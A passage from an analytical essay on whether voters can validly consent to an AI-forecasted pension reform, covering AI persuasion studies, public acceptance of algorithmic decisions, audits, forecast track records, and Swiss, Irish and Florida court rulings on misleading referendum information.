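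Participants in this study didn't have to accept or reject a recommendation with a right answer, so it doesn't directly test reliance on advice. But a voter who asked the pension system to justify itself would have to tell its true claims from its false ones, which these participants mostly couldn't do. Feeling better informed afterwards wouldn't show that she had told them apart.

The systems argued for whatever position the researchers gave them. If a chatbot could argue just as persuasively against the pension reform, a voter's change of mind after talking to it would be weak evidence that the reform was good. The ministry could test this by having the chatbot argue for the reform with some volunteers and against it with others, then comparing how far each group's views shifted.

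Even if the ministry meant its chatbot only to inform people, answering every question with a long list of facts favouring the reform could have much the same effect as the researchers' systems had. The researchers told their systems to persuade, which is a real difference, but they told them to do it by providing information. Shorter answers would probably make the chatbot less persuasive, though voters would also learn less from it.

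These effects also fade. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were paid volunteers who talked for about 14 minutes, which many voters wouldn't do. Still, if a ministry offered conversations in the week before the ballot, people would vote while the effect was near its strongest. Their views might shift back by the following spring, after the reform had become law.

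### Accepting an AI's decision

People might willingly accept decisions made with AI even if they can't judge them. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) reports that early research found people were averse to algorithms, but that more recent studies suggest their attitudes depend on the context and the system's design.

Engel cites a 2023 experiment by Yoan Hermstrüwer and Pascal Langenbach, who asked people to rate the fairness of government decisions about policing, school admissions and where to settle refugees. People rated decisions as fairest when a machine made predictions and humans remained heavily involved, and as least fair when the decisions were fully automated. In a 2026 article, Arian Henning and Langenbach report that giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer, which helps close the gap between AI and human decision-makers.

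These findings suggest that people would find the pension vote fairly acceptable, since officials would present the plan, give reasons for it and let the public decide. But people can rate a procedure as fair without knowing whether the humans in it do anything useful. For example, a procedure still has human involvement if an official approves every recommendation because she can't check any of them.

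People may also care less about the procedure than they seem to. Engel and two colleagues had participants earn money from a tedious task, then asked them to pay 30% of it in tax that would go to charitable organisations. Participants could pay for a say in which of ten organisations received the money. They paid more for rules that gave them more influence, and evaded less tax under those rules. But most participants also believed, correctly, that they would approve of the organisations other people chose. Engel concludes that they wanted a say mainly to get the result they liked.

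If voters think the same way, a survey that found 70% acceptance of the pension model might mostly show that 70% liked its plan. The ministry could check by telling one random group that the model had recommended a later retirement age and another that it had recommended higher contributions. If approval of the model differed greatly between the groups, the survey would be measuring opinions about pensions.

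Even steady approval wouldn't make the government's reliance on the model legitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt distinguish believing that someone is entitled to exercise power from that person being entitled to it. The public thought well of Volkswagen and Enron until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect such mistakes to be especially common with automated systems, because computers seem objective, companies often keep the details secret, and people stop questioning things they use every day. The roofer's neighbours might be comfortable with the model by 2040 without having learned anything new about whether it works.

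### Audits and second systems

If voters can't judge the advice, someone else, such as an independent auditor, might judge it for them. Audits work best when there is a specific fault to find. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that many American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future medical costs and used them as a measure of illness. Because Black patients had less access to care, hospitals spent less on them, and the algorithm underestimated how much help they needed. Cohen notes that an ordinary doctor or hospital could hardly have known this, so neither could have told patients about it.

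An audit of the pension model could catch a similar mistake, such as counting the fund as solvent in futures where it avoids running out of money by cutting everyone's pension. A voter who heard about this would know that the 85% didn't mean what she thought, without having to follow any calculations. But even after correcting every such mistake, the auditors still couldn't confirm that the chance was 85% rather than 70%.

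The ministry could also ask a second AI system, though its agreement is weaker evidence if the two systems tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each is right 80% of the time about which of two plans is better. If their errors are independent, both will be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right about 94% of the time.

Now suppose that 15 percentage points of each system's 20% error rate come from a shared source, such as flawed data about life expectancy that misleads both. Their agreement would raise the chance that they are right only from 80% to about 83%. Engel points out that different language models have probably learned from similar data. Two of them might agree on a pension forecast because they were trained on the same optimistic reports.

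Disagreement between AI systems can also be hard to interpret. Engel and his colleagues gave four language models three moral dilemmas about letting one person die to save five. In the first, all four chose to intervene more often than humans did. In the other two, Claude rarely chose to sacrifice the one person, while the other three models usually did. When the researchers instructed the models to follow particular moral principles, one adapted readily, but another hardly changed its answers. If two systems recommended different pension plans, their forecasts might differ, or they might weigh the interests of today's workers and tomorrow's pensioners differently. A voter would need to know which, because she could reasonably decide for herself how to weigh those interests.

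### Why a reform has no track record

Judging an AI adviser by its track record requires the least of the person relying on it. In 2018, the FDA allowed the sale of IDx-DR, an AI system that looks for eye damage in people with diabetes and decides whether to refer them to a specialist. No doctor has to interpret the images. The agency first reviewed a trial with 900 participants.

A trial like this is informative because it tests the system on the same question hundreds of times, and someone can soon check the answers. If such a system were right about 810 of 900 patients, its accuracy would be 90%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. A new patient who resembled those in the trial would have good reason to rely on it, even if she did not know how it analyzed her retina.

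The pension model's forecast can be tested only once, and nobody will know the result until 2060. Even then, the result will be weak evidence about whether the forecast was correct. Suppose Ana initially thinks the model's 85% chance of the fund surviving and a rival forecast of 50% are equally likely to be correct. If the fund survives, her confidence in the model should rise to only about 63%, because the fund could easily have survived under the rival forecast too. If the fund fails, her confidence should fall to about 23%, but she still couldn't rule the model out, because it gave a 15% chance of failure.

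She could learn much more from many similar forecasts. If 100 separate funds had each been given an 85% chance of surviving and about 85 had survived, the margin of error would be roughly seven percentage points. But no country reforms its pensions 100 times, and combining results from different countries would help less than it seems, because their pension systems differ and one worldwide recession could make many funds fail together.

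The same shortage of cases limits how well the model can be tested on the past. A forecast from 2026 to 2060 covers 34 years. The ministry would have to go back to 1958 to get just two separate periods of that length, and people then had different jobs and shorter lives. The model may also have been trained on data about those years, in which case it would partly be reproducing known outcomes instead of forecasting them.

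Another advantage of medicine is that researchers can compare patients who got a treatment with similar patients who didn't. If the country votes "yes", nobody will see what would have happened to the fund after a "no". The government could compare people born just before and just after the cut-off for the later retirement age, which would show how 14 more months of work affected their health. But this wouldn't show whether the reform had saved the fund, because both groups depend on the same fund.

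The best available track record would probably come from the estimates the model has to make to forecast solvency, such as births, deaths, wages and the number of people in work, which officials can check every year. A model that got next year's births badly wrong would deserve less trust about 2060. Its forecast might still fail even if the early estimates were right, since small errors can add up over 34 years and some important events happen only once in a generation.

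Voters would need to see these results before the ballot. If the ministry commissioned the model in January and held the vote in June, it would have almost no results to show them. If it published the model's yearly predictions for five years before the vote, Clara could compare them with what had happened and with economists' forecasts made by ordinary methods. She still couldn't check the 85%, but she would have some evidence about the adviser beyond its own description of itself.

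## How courts decide whether voters were properly informed

A track record wouldn't help Clara if the ministry misreported it. She might then want a judge to decide whether the people asking for her permission had told her the truth, as judges did for Canterbury and Montgomery. Courts in Switzerland, Ireland and Florida have reviewed the information behind public votes. One Swiss case concerned a vote on the retirement age and an error in official pension forecasts.

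### A Swiss vote on married couples' tax

On 28 February 2016, Swiss citizens voted on an initiative to stop the tax system from penalising marriage. The government opposed it and told voters in the official booklet that about 80,000 two-income married couples were paying extra federal tax. The initiative won in most cantons, Switzerland's member states, but it also needed a majority of voters and lost the popular vote by 50.8% to 49.2%.

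In June 2018, the government announced that the number of two-income couples was about 454,000. Its earlier figure was too low because the tax office had left out couples with children. Claude Béglé, who had voted for the initiative, asked for the vote to be annulled. He argued that the low figure had made the initiative look like an expensive favour to a privileged few, particularly as the cost estimate did not have the same mistake.

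The Swiss Federal Supreme Court's *1C_338/2018* (2019) explains when judges may reopen an old vote. Someone must have later discovered a serious irregularity that could have greatly influenced the result, and the facts must have existed at the time of the vote. The government argued that the figure of 454,000 couples failed this last condition because it came from newer data and a new method. The judges replied that Béglé was complaining about what voters had been told, not about the method, and that the true number of couples had existed in 2016 whether or not anyone had calculated it.

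The court annulled the vote on 10 April 2019. According to Swissinfo, it reasoned that the result was close and the irregularities severe, so the outcome might have been different. The initiative would have passed if 27,537 people had switched from "no" to "yes", but nobody had to identify such voters for the court to annul the result.

The Swiss never voted on the question again because the initiative's backers withdrew it, and the court upheld the withdrawal in *Initiative « Pour le couple et la famille »* (2020).

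### An error in a pension forecast

On 25 September 2022, the Swiss voted on two linked pension reforms. One raised value-added tax to pay for state pensions and passed with 55.1%. The other raised women's retirement age to match men's and passed with 50.5%, a margin of 31,195 votes. In its booklet, the government estimated that the pension system needed about 18.5 billion francs over ten years and that the reforms would provide 17.3 billion. Newspapers and political parties repeated the first figure, which ordinary voters had no practical way to check.

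In August 2024, the Federal Social Insurance Office announced that its forecasts of pension spending were too high, and blamed two faulty formulas in a computer program. It first put the error at about 4 billion francs for 2033. After building two new models and comparing them with two from outside institutes, it lowered the estimate to 2.5 billion, out of total spending of about 69 billion. The Greens and the women's section of the Social Democrats asked the court to annul the vote on women's retirement age.

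In December 2024 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court unanimously refused to annul the 2022 vote. Its judgment, *1C_487/2024* (2024), compares that vote with the one in 2016. In 2016 the government had presented its number as a fact, and the true number was more than five times as high. In 2022 it had given a ten-year forecast, which the judges considered highly uncertain. They left open whether the error in the forecast was serious, and held that it was in any case too small to justify annulling the vote. The closeness of the results can't explain why the judges treated the two votes differently, because the 2022 vote was closer.

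The judges also thought that annulment would undermine legal certainty, people's ability to rely on the law as it stands. Annulling the 2016 "no" vote left nothing to undo, because it had changed no law. But the 2022 reforms had been in force for almost a year, and according to The Swiss Times' *Voting complaints have no chance before the Federal Supreme Court* (2024), the judges thought the consequences of reversing them would be hardly manageable.

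An earlier case suggests that this last consideration matters a great deal. Voters narrowly approved a corporate tax reform in 2008, and it reduced tax revenue by ten times as much as the government had projected. In 2011 the court called the error serious but let the result stand because the reform was already in force, according to The Swiss Times' *Federal Court has overturned federal vote for the time being*. The pension reform might therefore have stood even with a much larger error.

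How large an error seems also depends on what it is compared with. The 2.5 billion francs were less than 4% of forecast pension spending in 2033, but roughly a third of the deficit of more than 7 billion that the office had forecast for that year. A voter deciding whether the system needed rescuing would probably care more about the comparison with the deficit.

The court's treatment of uncertainty is also open to question. Swiss law requires the government to present significant uncertainties as uncertainties. The passages the judges quote from the booklet give single figures with words such as "about" and "estimated", but no ranges. The judges found that the government had not concealed anything essential. But if the forecast was uncertain enough to excuse a large error, voters had good reason to want to know how uncertain it was.

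The formulas may not have been wrong. Töny (2024) reports that an outside inquiry found no errors in them, only that the office had built them into the model without enough methodological depth. If specialists can disagree about whether a conventional model contains a mistake, judges will find it even harder to identify one in an opaque AI system.

### One-sided information in Ireland

In 2012 the Irish government proposed a constitutional amendment on children's rights. Under the principle from an earlier case, *McKenna*, the government may not spend public money to promote one side in a referendum. The minister for children had €1.1 million for a website, a booklet and advertisements. Mark McCrystal, a Dublin engineer, argued that these materials favoured a "yes" vote.

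The Supreme Court of Ireland agreed on 8 November, two days before the vote, that the minister had spent the money in a way that was "not fair, equal or impartial". Her department had also admitted a "mis-statement" in the booklet, according to The Irish Times' *Children's referendum to go ahead despite critical Supreme Court ruling*. McCrystal didn't have to show that anyone meant to break the rules. The minister later told parliament that her department had not set out to disregard the constitution and that nobody in the case had claimed it had, according to the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann Debate* (2012).

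The vote went ahead, and 58% chose "yes" on a turnout of 33.49%. In *Joanna Jordan v Minister for Children and Youth Affairs and Others*, a voter asked the High Court to annul the result. The court refused in 2013 because she had not shown that the campaign had probably affected the outcome.

On appeal, the Supreme Court applied an easier test. According to The Irish Times' *Supreme Court rejects appeal on Children's Referendum*, the judges asked whether it was "reasonably possible" that the minister's actions had materially affected the outcome of the referendum as a whole. Jordan still lost. At least eight of every 100 voters would have had to switch from "yes" to "no" to erase the majority, and the court had ordered a remedy before polling day. The chief justice thought a reasonable person would trust the result.

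Critics think the challenger shouldn't have to prove anything about the result. An article in Village points to the 1995 Irish divorce referendum, which passed by about 9,000 votes. The Supreme Court rejected a challenge to that result too, and declined to "go behind the backs of the people". The article suggests that a government that has acted unlawfully should have to show that its actions did not affect the result. This seems fairer, since the government caused the problem. But ballots are secret and neither side can prove much about them, so in a close vote the side with the burden of proof will usually lose.

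### A misleading ballot in Florida

Florida's constitution used to forbid "cruel or unusual" punishment. In 1998 the state legislature proposed changing this to "cruel and unusual" and tying its meaning to the US Supreme Court's reading of the federal constitution. The change would have removed any additional protection that Florida gave its residents. The ballot gave only the amendment's title and a summary. The title began "Preservation of the Death Penalty", and neither told voters they would be giving up an independent state right. According to WFSU's *Rev. Dr. James Armstrong v. Katherine Harris* (1999), 72.8% of voters approved it.

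The Florida Supreme Court struck down the amendment by four votes to three. Shaw (2000) wrote for the majority in *Armstrong v. Harris* that the ballot was misleading because it implied that the amendment would promote people's rights and hid the amendment's main effect. The majority rejected the state's argument that a court should intervene only if the legislature had engaged in fraud or trickery.

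The majority didn't require evidence that a better summary would have changed the result. It accepted that a favourable vote can cure a minor technical defect, but if the defect goes to the heart of an amendment, nobody can know how people would have voted had they been told the whole truth. Under the Irish test the amendment would probably have survived, because almost 23 of every 100 voters would have had to switch their votes.

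Florida is also stricter about where voters must be able to find accurate information. In an earlier case from Sarasota County, officials printed the full text of a proposal but didn't mention that it would take away a review board's existing right to meet whenever it liked. They argued that public hearings and press coverage had informed voters, but the court ruled that the ballot itself had to do so. Swiss judges, by contrast, consider everything voters could have learned from the government, the parties and the media. A pensions ministry that mentioned the chance of failure only in a technical report would therefore have a better defence in Switzerland than in Florida.

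The dissenters in *Armstrong* objected that judges have no constitutional authority to veto an amendment proposed by the legislature (quoted in the Florida Department of Law Enforcement's *A Review of Selected Cases*). The chief justice suggested that voters could punish the legislators at the next election. Another judge answered that voting them out wouldn't remove the amendment from the constitution.

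According to *Sancho v. Smith*, the legislature later proposed the identical amendment with a different summary, and voters approved it in 2002. The original summary may therefore not have changed the result in 1998. The second vote still had a purpose, because this time the public had a fair opportunity to know what it was approving.

### What a patient has to prove

A patient who would have agreed to an operation anyway is in a similar position to Florida's voters in 1998, but she would usually lose in court. To win damages for a doctor's failure to disclose a risk, a patient normally has to show that the risk materialised and that she would have decided differently had she known.

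The judges in *Canterbury* decided to ask what a prudent person in the patient's position would have done if told of the risk, because someone who has been paralysed will naturally say that he would have refused the operation, and may sincerely believe it. Other American courts ask what the particular patient would have done.

In *Montgomery*, the UK Supreme Court concluded that the mother would probably have chosen a caesarean if she had been told of the risk. The court relied partly on the obstetrician's reason for not telling her, which was that women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean. If a ministry withheld information from voters because it feared they would say no, its opponents could likewise use that reason as evidence that the omission mattered.

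British judges have sometimes relaxed the requirement. In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), a surgeon had not warned a patient that a back operation carried a 1–2% risk of serious nerve damage, and the damage occurred. Had she been warned, she would have postponed the operation and taken further advice, but she couldn't say she would never have had it, and the risk would have been the same on another day. The House of Lords still decided in her favour, by three votes to two, largely because the duty to warn would otherwise do little to protect a patient's choice.

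| Dispute | What went wrong | What the court asked about the decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical medical claim | Doctor did not disclose a material risk | Would the patient, or a prudent one, have chosen differently? | Damages if so |
| Swiss tax vote, 2016 | Government gave a false number | Could a serious error have changed a close result? | Annulled |
| Swiss pension vote, 2022 | Official forecast was too high | Was the error large enough to justify annulment? | Upheld |
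| Irish children's referendum, 2012 | Minister paid for one-sided information | Is a material effect on the result reasonably possible? | Upheld |
| Florida amendment, 1998 | Ballot hid the main effect | Nothing, because the defect was fundamental | Struck down |

A patient can at least testify about what she would have done, but a court can't question millions of voters and would have little reason to believe those who now regretted their vote. Judges in Switzerland and Ireland therefore look at the margin of the vote and how serious the fault was.

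The remedies also differ. A court can award a patient damages without undoing her operation, but it can't award damages to an electorate for a misleading leaflet. Judges who must either annul a vote or uphold it have a strong reason to uphold it, especially after people have started to rely on the new law. A court's decision to uphold a result therefore doesn't show that the public gave valid consent. Similarly, a patient's consent may have been invalid even if she can't win damages.

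### False information, not ignorance

The Swiss judges ask whether voters were objectively able to form an opinion from the available information, and the Florida judges ask whether voters had an opportunity to know what they were deciding. None of these courts measured what voters knew. Both tests are closer to the view that fair disclosure is enough than to Faden and Beauchamp's demand for substantial understanding.

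Ben, who read the 85% as a guarantee, would therefore have a case only if the ministry's wording had misled him. If the leaflet clearly stated the 15% chance of failure and most voters still misunderstood it, these courts would probably not annul the result. It would be hard to do so consistently, because they would have to decide which facts every voter needs to know, and losing campaigns could challenge almost any vote by commissioning a survey.

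Courts usually void a result only if officials were responsible for a serious fault. In Switzerland and Ireland, the challenger must also connect that fault to the outcome. False information isn't always enough to void a vote. The Swiss government's tax projections in 2008 were badly wrong, but the vote stood.

The duty of fairness applies mainly to official information. In *Jordan v Ireland*, the Irish High Court held that a health minister was entitled to campaign for a "yes" vote. A pensions minister could likewise make speeches in favour of the model's plan. She would be more likely to breach the duty if she spent public money on a chatbot that argued for it.

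### What a court could catch in an AI analysis

Courts are best at comparing what officials knew with what they told people. If the pension model had given the fund a 70% chance of survival and officials had printed 85% in the leaflet, a judge could find the mistake without understanding the calculations. A judge could also rule on a case in which a ministry hid a failed test. The Swiss court is particularly willing to review information that only the government had, because nobody else could have corrected it during the campaign.

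If the ministry publishes an opaque model in full, the challengers seem to have a stronger argument than the officials. Officials could say that economists had every opportunity to challenge the model, but the challengers could answer that nobody was able to follow it. Courts review secret information because public debate can't test it, and public debate can't test published information that nobody can interpret either.

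A ballot question called "Securing your pension" that didn't mention the extra 14 months would fail Florida's test. Ireland's rule against one-sided spending could apply to the ministry's chatbot, and its transcripts would give a court better evidence than usual of what officials told people.

A forecast that is honestly reported but wrong would be much harder to challenge. Suppose the leaflet gives the fund a 50% chance of surviving without the reform and an 85% chance with it. Two years later, the developer finds a fault, and the corrected figures are 75% and 88%. Voters accepted 14 more months of work for an improvement of 35 percentage points, but will get an improvement of only 13 points. The difference would matter a great deal to the roofer, but judges who followed the Swiss pension case could call the mistake an error in an uncertain forecast and add that the reform was already in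 force.

The developer might never find such a fault. The Swiss office noticed that its spending forecasts looked too high and traced the problem to two formulas. A machine-learning system may have no single formula to correct, because its mistake could be spread across millions of numbers.

Irish judges have been cautious about ruling against official statements on disputed technical questions. In *Doherty v Referendum Commission*, which concerned a European treaty on public finances, the court could not hold that an official body's statements were clearly wrong or likely to affect the result. It would probably say the same about an 85% forecast that two economists accepted and a third rejected. It also could not easily object to the model's goal or discount rate, because these may be bad choices but aren't false statements.

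If the fund failed in 2060, it would be too late to challenge a vote held in 2026. The failure would be a new fact, and Swiss courts reopen votes only for facts that already existed when the vote was held. They have accepted challenges two and three years after a vote and have left open whether a ten-year limit applies. Such a limit would expire in 2036, 24 years before the fund failed.

Review before the ballot avoids some of these problems, because no law has to be reversed and nobody has to guess how people would have voted. McCrystal got a ruling within days, but by then some islands had already started voting. In *Advisory Opinion to the Attorney General re Adult Use of Marijuana*, the Florida Supreme Court kept a proposal off the ballot because its summary was "affirmatively misleading". An early review of the pension leaflet could correct the wording in time, but it couldn't catch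 a fault in the model that nobody had yet discovered.

A court could also enforce a duty to test the leaflet on a sample of voters by checking whether the ministry had run the survey, published the results and corrected the passages that people misread. A court would find it much harder to decide how many voters must understand the leaflet before the vote can go ahead, so parliament would probably have to set that number.
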